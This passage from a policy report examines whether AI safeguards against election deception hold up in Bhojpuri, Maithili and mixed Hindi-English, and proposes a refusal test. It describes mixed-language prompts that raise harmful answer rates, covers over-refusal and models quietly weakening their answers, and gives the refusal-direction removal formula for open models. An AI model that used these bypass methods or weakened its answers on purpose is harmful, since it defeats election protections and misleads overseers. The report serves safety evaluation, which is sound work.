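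When the models could answer freely, the program counted between 93 and 100 percent of attacks as successful. This is weak evidence that the safeguards failed completely, because the tasks were still harmless and any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. A correct summary of the passage about doors scored the same as an answer that broke the model's rules.

The study also included plainly harmful prompts about dangerous chemicals, biological hazards and illegal access. When answering freely, the models failed to refuse between 12 and 21 percent of them. Each model received 60 such prompts, or five per language, so a single answer could change the result for Hindi by 20 percentage points. For most models, the program found none of its listed dangerous terms in the answers. These prompts test safety better than the thousands of harmless ones, but there are too few to compare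 languages.

In this study, "mixed" means that a passage entirely in Hindi has some lines in Devanagari and others in Latin letters. The study does not measure what happens when a user mixes Hindi and English. Software produced all of the romanised text, so its spelling is more regular than what people type on their phones.

### Mixed Hindi and English

That comparison comes from *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested three small open models on harmful questions in English, then on the same questions in English mixed with each of ten other languages, of which Hindi and Bengali were the only Indian ones. The mixed Hindi questions followed Hindi grammar, with about 40 percent of the words in English. One set of questions concerned harms recognised everywhere, and a smaller set concerned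 local ones, such as caste discrimination. The table shows the share of answers in the Hindi part of the study that GPT-4o judged harmful.

| Model | General harms, English | General harms, mixed | Local harms, English | Local harms, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4B | 5.4% | 74.2% | 45.0% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 65.3% | 80.0% | 93.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 86.3% |

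Mixing Hindi into English prompts raised the rate of harmful answers by 26 to 69 percentage points on general harms. The increase was smaller on local harms because the models already gave many harmful answers in English. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to four in five plain English questions about Indian prejudices. For a campaign message about caste, the subject may therefore matter as much as the language.

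The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The English percentages for general harms correspond to 4, 29 and 14 answers out of 74. None of the mixed percentages matches a whole number out of 74, so the researchers may have scored a different number of answers for the mixed questions. No human checked GPT-4o's judgments, and software generated the mixed questions. But an increase from 5 to 74 percent is too large for chance or a few wrong labels to explain.

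The study did not test plain Hindi, so it can't separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of using a language other than English. Hindi alone might account for much of the increase. In the tests by Mondal and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers about twice as often in Indian languages as in English. The German results suggest that mixing also increases harmful answers. Phi-4B's rate rose from 8 percent in English to 84 percent in mixed German and English, its worst result in any of the ten languages, and this can't be due to a shortage of German text, which is plentiful online.

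The published examples are questions that take a prejudice for granted, such as one asking how immigrants damage historical sites. GPT-4o counted an answer as harmful if it was unsafe, disrespectful of a culture or not neutral. Such answers are close to what a campaign would need to stir up hostility between communities, but they give little evidence of whether a model would invent supporters or write a notice with a false polling date.

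Banerjee and colleagues trace the failures to a change in which words influence the answer. They estimated each word's influence on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, the word for the damage scored 0.92 in English, but its Hindi equivalent, *nuksan*, scored only 0.33 in the mixed version. The score for "immigrants" fell from 0.87 to 0.41 even though the word was in English both times, so not knowing the Hindi word can't explain that drop. The sentence around a word evidently affects how much weight the model gives it. This fits the weaker harm signal that Aziz and colleagues found in other languages, but both findings show only that the signal and the refusals weaken together.

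Other researchers have used mixed-language prompts to get past safeguards, which confirms that the weakness exists but doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter it.

All three models in the study are small, and current commercial models are likely to be much less affected. *Indi-RomCoM* offers indirect evidence, because it tested larger models on seven ordinary tasks, including arithmetic and spotting toxic text, in romanised mixtures of English and four Indian languages. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.7 percent in English and 61.2 percent with the heaviest mixing. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 61.4 to 54.1 percent, while the small Mistral-3B fell from 37.2 to 19.7 percent. Scores were highest in the Hindi mixture. The benchmark does not measure refusals, but if the best models lose only about a tenth of their score on such text, they probably lose only a little of their ability to recognise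 a harmful request in it.

*Indi-RomCoM* reports identical scores for three different models at every level of mixing, which looks like a copying error. The low scores for spotting toxic text are hard to compare with scores for other tasks because the toxic passages were far more heavily mixed. Even at the lightest setting, their average mixing score was 0.85, compared with 0.25 across all tasks. Models may find romanised abuse hard to recognise mainly because so little English remained in it.

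Small models are also less reliable about facts outside English, which makes a ban on deception harder to enforce. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same factual questions in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. All three invented answers substantially more often in Hindi and in the mixture than in English. A model that makes up facts in mixed Hindi-English is ill-suited to detecting false campaign claims. It could also give a voter the wrong polling date even if no one asked it to deceive.

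Low harm scores in mixed text call for the same caution as low scores in Maithili. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) found that open models showed fewer stereotypes in mixed Hindi-English than in single languages. The paper suggests that the models had seen too little mixed text to pick up the stereotypes, so the result is not evidence of good safety training.

*BanglaShield* (2026) shows that guards can be built for this kind of text. It presents a classifier for Bangla written in its own script, in Latin letters and mixed with English.

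### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri recorded fewer successes when they changed the script, while Banerjee and colleagues recorded more harmful answers when they mixed the languages. The results differ mainly because the first study used harmless tasks and the second used harmful questions. The lower score in the first study therefore meant that models refused more requests they should have accepted, while the higher score in the second meant that they answered more questions they should have declined.

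The studies also used different baselines. One compared romanised Hindi with Hindi in Devanagari, and the other compared mixed Hindi-English with English. Both results could be right, since a model could do worse in Devanagari than in English and also become more hesitant when Hindi is written in Latin letters. The form the models had to fill in probably widened the difference, because it made them refuse harmless tasks they accepted in free text.

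Both results could have the same cause. A model that reads informal Hindi poorly will be worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, so it may refuse a voter's ordinary question and answer a prejudiced one. Qwen2.5-72B made both kinds of error in Telugu. No study has yet tested the same models on harmful and harmless requests in Devanagari, Latin letters and mixed Hindi-English, so this explanation remains an inference.

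The mixed version of the campaign worker's false notice, *voting ab Thursday ko hogi*, keeps its two most important words in English, so a model should understand it more easily than the Bhojpuri version, which uses *biyaphe* for Thursday. But "immigrants" was also in English, and it still lost half of its influence when the rest of the sentence was in Hindi.

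## What adequate coverage would require

Coverage of Bhojpuri and Maithili would be adequate if a model refused forbidden political requests in those languages about as reliably as in English, and helped with permitted ones about as often. No published result shows this for any model. A test could show it, but a model that passed would still need other safeguards, because campaigns also use voice tools and open models, and some deceptive requests look innocent.

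Much of the method already exists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body founded by leading AI companies, recommends that testers employ native speakers, check model judges separately in each language, and report results by script and type of harm.

The brief concerns cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For weapons, it recommends measuring how much a model adds to what the user could do without it. That measure does not suit election deception, because a Bhojpuri speaker can write a false polling notice without help, so almost any model would look harmless. It makes more sense to measure whether the model follows its developer's rules.

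The table matches each requirement for a test to a failure it would catch.

| Requirement | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Forbidden and permitted requests in every language | A model that looks safe in Maithili because it refuses anything political |
| Both Devanagari and Latin letters | A model that refuses formal Hindi but not Hindi as people type it |
| A separate check of language ability | Low harm scores that come from poor Maithili |
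| Native speakers as scorers | Answers that a model judge misreads, as in Telugu |
| No hint that a test is under way | Refusals that weaken in ordinary use |
| Runs with and without the system prompt | A system prompt that makes refusals worse, as with Haiku 4.5 |
| A connection from India | Restrictions that apply only to users in India |
| A separate score for political deception | A political weakness hidden by good results on weapons |

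### Writing the requests

Each request needs nine versions. One is in English. Six are in Hindi, Bhojpuri and Maithili, with each language written once in Devanagari and once in Latin letters. The last two mix Hindi and English, one entirely in Latin letters and the other in both scripts. The unmixed Hindi versions provide the comparison that the study by Banerjee and colleagues lacked.

To produce these versions, testers could give native speakers a short brief, such as "a notice telling one village that polling has moved from Tuesday to Thursday", and ask them to type the request as they would to a chatbot. The requests would then have the same purpose but not the same wording. Translating English prompts would be the cheapest method, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that translation shifts meanings and misses harms with no English counterpart.

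People who know local politics should help write the briefs. The best precedent in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) is Samiksha, a set of health tests that its creators developed with Indian community health workers. The workers explained which terms patients use and how long they like answers to be. Party volunteers and local reporters in Bihar could do the same for campaign messages.

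Each forbidden request should have a permitted partner that is as similar as possible:

| Permitted request | Forbidden partner |
|---|---|
| A notice with the official polling date | The same notice with a later date |
| A list of accepted identity documents | The same list with a false demand for a caste certificate |
| Talking points on a legislator's record | The same points with an invented quotation |
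| A speech on farm policy for the candidate | The same speech for an actor posing as an independent farmer |

A model that reacts only to words such as "vote" or "caste" will respond the same way to both items in a pair. The pairs also control for language ability, since a false notice requires no more skill in Maithili than a true one.

A model often lacks the information to identify a wrong polling date, so the test has to supply it. Testers could state in some requests that the date is false, and in others include the official schedule and ask for a notice that contradicts it. If a request does neither, the model's help should not count as a failure. Testers need to report results for the two kinds of request separately, because Kaneko and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the request did not call the article fake.

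Another 100 or so prompts should come from the disputed class, such as requests for separate, honest appeals to different castes. These need no pass mark, since their purpose is to test whether a model that helps with such a request in English also helps in Bhojpuri.

### How many prompts the test needs

Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of forbidden requests in English and 90 percent in Bhojpuri. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 430 forbidden requests in each language:

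n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The middle term reflects how much each rate varies by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps take far more prompts to detect than large ones.

| Refusal rates to tell apart | Forbidden requests per language |
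|---|---|
| 95% and 75% | About 45 |
| 95% and 85% | About 140 |
| 95% and 90% | About 430 |
| 95% and 93% | About 2,200 |
| 99% and 98% | About 2,300 |

A test with 140 requests could detect most of the gaps that researchers have found in small open models. It would probably miss a difference between 99 and 98 percent in a leading commercial model, even though the failure rate is twice as high at 98 percent.

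The same 430 requests would also help to show that a model's refusal rates in two languages are about equal. If the model refused 95 percent in both, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3 points, small enough to rule out a 5-point gap. With 45 requests, the margin would be 9 points, so finding no difference would not rule out a gap of that size.

If a model makes no errors on a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of prompts, at 95 percent confidence. That limit is 1 percent for the 300 harmful prompts in Anthropic's election test, but it would be nearly 7 percent for the 45 political prompts in each language of *IndicSafe*.

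These figures hold only if each request is independent evidence. If the 430 requests were ten rewordings each of 43 ideas, a model that failed on one wording would often fail on the others. With a correlation of 0.2 between rewordings, the set would be only as informative as about 150 independent requests (430 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)). It is better to write requests for new ideas than to add rewordings of the same ones.

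Using the same briefs in both languages can reduce the number needed. If the model behaved differently in English and Bhojpuri on only 9 percent of the briefs, about 280 would be enough to detect the 5-point gap. Comparing all eight other versions with English raises the number again, because each comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. Without pairing, keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent would take about 700 requests per version. A tester with a smaller budget could name two main comparisons in advance, Bhojpuri with English and Maithili with English, and treat the rest as exploratory.

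Users can also repeat a request that was refused. If a model refuses 90 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks three times has a 27 percent chance of getting an answer. Testers should therefore run each request several times and report both the average refusal rate and the share of requests that the model refused every time. They should also test a smaller set of longer conversations, since a campaign worker whose request is refused will often rephrase it.

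The full test has 430 forbidden, 430 permitted and 100 disputed requests, each in nine versions, for a total of 8,640 prompts. The permitted requests would be enough to distinguish an over-refusal rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent.

### Scoring the answers

Two native speakers should score every answer without seeing each other's scores or a model judge's label. They would record whether the model refused and whether a campaign could use what it wrote. A third speaker could settle disagreements, but the testers should still publish the original disagreement rate, because a message that Maithili speakers disagree about may be a disputed case assigned to the wrong class.

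A model judge could take over some of the work in later rounds once testers have measured its errors in each language. Suppose a judge catches 60 percent of the truly harmful answers in Maithili and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. If it marks 12 percent of all answers as harmful, the true rate is about 17 percent:

(0.12 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) ≈ 0.17

If a judge that catches 95 percent of harmful answers also gave a rate of 12 percent, the true rate would be about 11 percent. Comparing the judge's raw scores in English and Maithili could therefore hide a real gap.

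The permitted requests also test language ability. If speakers find 85 percent of a model's true polling notices in Maithili usable, its false ones should be about as good. A model that refuses 60 percent of forbidden requests should then give usable harmful answers to about 34 percent of them (0.40 × 0.85). If speakers find usable harmful answers to only 10 percent, the model is probably weakening its answers, for example by adding a warning or leaving out the date. Asking the model in a separate conversation to explain each request in English would show whether it understood what the user wanted.

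The test prompts need protection. The Frontier Model Forum points out that prompts can leak into training data, and that leaks are harder to detect in other languages because translated copies look new. Testers could publish a sample of the prompts, keep the rest private, and replace some before each major election.

Outside testers also need the developer's permission, or at least a promise not to punish them. Someone who sends hundreds of requests for false notices in Bhojpuri looks like an influence operation to an account-monitoring system. Bhatia and colleagues argue for protections like those given to security researchers who look for software flaws. They also object to companies choosing their own evaluators.

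### Guards and account monitoring

The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether safeguards fail outside English because of the model, the classifiers around it or both, and recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. The same 8,640 prompts could be used for both tests. Running them through a guard classifier alone would show how many forbidden requests it misses and how many permitted ones it blocks. This check matters most for guards that are listed as supporting Bhojpuri and Maithili but have no published accuracy for either language.

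If the service identifies the language before choosing a guard, testers should also record which language it detected. The service might catch 85 percent of forbidden Bhojpuri requests when it identifies the language correctly and 60 percent when it mistakes them for Hindi. Running both the Bhojpuri and Hindi guards when the language is uncertain would catch more forbidden requests, but it would also block more permitted ones, up to 10 percent if each guard wrongly flags a different 5 percent.

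Even an accurate guard can't replace account monitoring. Anthropic found election-rule violations in about 1 in 50,000 US conversations. If the rate were the same in Bhojpuri, a million conversations would contain about 20 violations. A guard that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everything else would produce 18 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewers would have to read more than 500 conversations that broke no rules for every violation they found.

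Misuse is easier to detect when a system reviews an account's requests together. One user who asks for 200 comments written as if by different villagers is easier to find than 200 users who each ask for one. But a system that looks for similar wording may miss an operation that spreads its requests across languages. The same false notice in Hindi, Bhojpuri, Maithili and mixed text can look like four small projects, so the system has to compare meanings too.

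Developers also need at least a few reviewers who read Bhojpuri and Maithili and know the region's politics, especially in the last days before a vote, when a false polling date does harm within hours.

### Voice tools and open models

A text-to-speech tool receives the whole script, so it could check the content as well as the speaker's consent. It could run a guard classifier before producing any audio and block a false polling date even when the party has permission to use the voice. The classifier would need to understand Bhojpuri, which is the same problem a chatbot has. A tool that changes one recorded voice into another has no script, so its maker would first have to transcribe the speech.

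Automated callers that answer questions need a separate test. Native speakers could phone them and ask, in Bhojpuri or Maithili, whether they are talking to a person. A system would fail if it disclosed that it was a machine when asked in English but gave an evasive answer in Maithili.

Open-weight models are the hardest case, because users can remove the safeguards. One method reverses the experiment in which Aziz and colleagues increased refusals by strengthening a signal inside the model. The user derives a refusal direction r in the same way, from prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers, and removes it from the list of numbers h at each layer:

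h′ = h − (h · r)r

The new list has no component along r, so the signal that would normally trigger a refusal is gone. Removing that signal takes no retraining, but a short round of further training on examples of compliance can have a similar effect.

Developers of open models can make some dangerous knowledge harder to recover by leaving it out of the training data. This might work for knowledge about weapons, but it can't work for election deception, because writing a false polling notice in Bhojpuri takes the same abilities as writing a true one.

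Tests of open models are still worth running because many people will use the released version unchanged, or through an app whose owner can add a guard and monitor accounts. Companies that adapt a model should repeat the tests, since the original developer's results may no longer hold. If someone deliberately strips the safeguards, the remaining defences are outside the model, such as limits on forwarding and quick corrections from election officials. A correction in Bhojpuri or Maithili helps voters no matter which tool wrote the false notice. More than 260 of the Election Commission's media and communication officers attended a conference on misinformation in July 2026, according to ANI's *CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation* (2026).

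### What Indian rules cover

Indian rules mostly cover published content and hardly address what a model will write on request. On 6 May 2024, during the general election, the Election Commission told parties to take down deepfakes and other false content within three hours of learning about it. Parties also had to warn the members responsible and report fake accounts to the platforms.

A second advisory, issued on 24 October 2025, about two weeks before Bihar began voting, required parties and candidates to label AI-generated or altered images, audio and video used in campaigning, but not written messages. The label had to cover at least 10 percent of the picture or the first 10 percent of an audio clip. Parties also had to name whoever was responsible for the material and keep records of who made it and when. Unlabelled videos of Modi speaking in local dialects, like those made for the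 Bihar campaign, would break these rules.

Both advisories are addressed to parties and candidates, so they do not directly bind AI developers or the owners of anonymous Facebook pages. Timing also limits them, because the Commission relies heavily on the Model Code of Conduct, a set of campaign rules that takes effect when it announces the election dates and lapses when the election ends. For Uttar Pradesh's last assembly election, it announced the dates on 8 January 2022, about a month before voting began. The AI picture of Akhilesh Yadav as a demon king appeared in October 2026, months before the expected vote. Nanjappa lists seven states due to vote in 2027, and much of the campaigning in each can happen before the code applies.

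The Information Technology Rules apply all year. An amendment in force since 20 February 2026 covers "synthetically generated information", which Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* defines as realistic audio or visual content that people could take for a real person or event. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer and label synthetic content. According to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, the rules also prohibit depicting people or events falsely in ways that are likely to deceive. The final version dropped the draft's 10 percent label size, so a label that satisfies the rules may be too small for the Election Commission's advisory.

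The definition does not cover text, although a minister told parliament in August 2026 that the threat from deepfakes included synthetic text (Prokerala, *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown*, 2026). Under the general rule on unlawful content, platforms must still remove a false polling notice within three hours of an order from a court or an authorised official, down from 36 hours previously. But WhatsApp encrypts private messages, so neither the company nor an official can see a notice in a neighbourhood group unless a member reports it.

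Leaving text out of the labelling requirement is probably sensible, since people use chatbots even to correct spelling, and short AI-written messages are hard to identify. But it means that for text, the developer's safeguards must do the job that the rules give platforms for video.

*India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation*, by WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video evidence, argues that the rules' wording might cover model developers but that the duties fall on platforms in practice. WITNESS also objects that the rules rely on unreliable detection software and give users no way to appeal. During an election, a politician could have a genuine video removed by alleging that it is fake. This objection is strong because a three-hour limit encourages platforms to remove content before checking it.

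Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech* reports that the government gave platforms time to install AI-labelling tools before it enforced the rules strictly. In April 2026, the ministry proposed that labels stay visible throughout a video, according to ThePrint.

None of these measures requires a developer to test refusals in any language. A short clause could require companies with more than a certain number of Indian users to publish refusal and over-refusal rates for each major Indian language, and leave the test design to independent experts.

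### Promises to test in more languages

Thirteen developers have already promised something close to this by signing the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Sarvam among the signatories. The two commitments are to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts and to publish anonymised data on how people use AI.

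Both commitments are voluntary. Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the stated aim of the language commitment as making models more reliable and accessible beyond English-speaking markets. A company could meet that aim by testing its models on exam questions in Maithili, without ever measuring refusals. In *India's AI Trajectory*, The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing schemes such as the Hiroshima AI Process, which asks them a common set of questions about their practices. Those reports would be a natural place to publish results by language, and the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, is a reasonable deadline.

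The commitment on usage data could also help. If developers published how many conversations take place in Bhojpuri, Maithili and romanised Hindi, testers would know in which of these a weak safeguard would affect the most people.

India announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025, under the government's IndiaAI Mission. The mission's published work has focused on other problems. IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh in Cyber Safety* (2026) describes 13 approved projects, including one that detects cloned voices in real time. The IT ministry's *Inspect India Evals* is a better starting point for testing refusals, since it already runs the same harmful prompts in several languages. Adding Bhojpuri, Maithili and a political module would mainly require people to write and score the prompts.

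Indian institutions could also join international safety testing. Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint test that included Telugu, but the Frontier Model Forum did not list India among the participants. MLCommons, an industry consortium, plans to extend its AILuminate safety benchmark to Hindi and Tamil.

### Cost, over-refusal and disputed cases

No developer can afford to run 8,640 prompts for each regional group of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers, with full testing for a set of high-priority languages and a minimum standard for those with little available text. It adds that tests of deliberate attacks should cover more languages than tests of ordinary use, because an attacker can pick any language. Bhojpuri is a strong candidate for full testing because it has more than 50 million speakers and a large state election is approaching. For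 smaller languages, 140 forbidden and 140 permitted requests would still be enough to detect a 10-point gap.

The full test would also be fairly inexpensive, at about 1.15 million rupees (roughly $12,400) in wages. This assumes that each prompt takes ten minutes to write, that two people spend three minutes each scoring every answer, and that they earn 500 rupees an hour. Writing would then take 1,440 hours and scoring 864. Rathore's personalised videos and calls in Ajmer cost about twice as much. Management and training would add to the total, but developers could share the prompts, and scoring another model's answers would cost only about $4,600. Round-the-clock review is more expensive because it takes about five full-time staff to keep one position filled, though a developer might need it only around elections.

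Over-refusal is a more serious objection, because safeguards that lean towards refusal would deny Maithili speakers political help that English speakers get. Anthropic's US figures imply about 255 election conversations for each one that breaks its rules. Suppose a stricter safeguard raised refusals of forbidden requests in Maithili from 70 to 90 percent and over-refusal from 4 to 9 percent. At that ratio, it would turn away about 64 legitimate users for every additional forbidden request it stopped.

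The ratio isn't decisive, because one deceptive user can reach thousands of voters, but it is a reason why a developer should have to meet a limit on over-refusal as well as a target for refusals. When the model declines to write the false date, it can also offer a notice with the official one, which barely inconveniences an honest user who made a mistake.

Someone also has to decide disputed cases. A company in San Francisco is poorly placed to judge whether an appeal to one caste insults another. The Indian government knows the context, but the parties that control it also compete in the elections. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* warns that amendments proposed in March risk expanding censorship and weakening due process. In August the IT ministry was considering bringing one part into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY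 set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). That part would make online services follow the ministry's advisories or risk legal action. If it applied to chatbots, officials could decide what a model may write about an election without passing a new rule each time.

It would be safer for the developer's published policy to define what is forbidden and for a panel of native speakers to judge whether a particular message in Bhojpuri or Maithili falls under it. The panel should include supporters of rival parties and members of different castes, because the people an insult targets are often the first to recognise it. If the panel disagrees, the testers can publish the disagreement and leave the request out of the refusal rate. In those cases, a developer could either help or refuse, provided it does the same in English.
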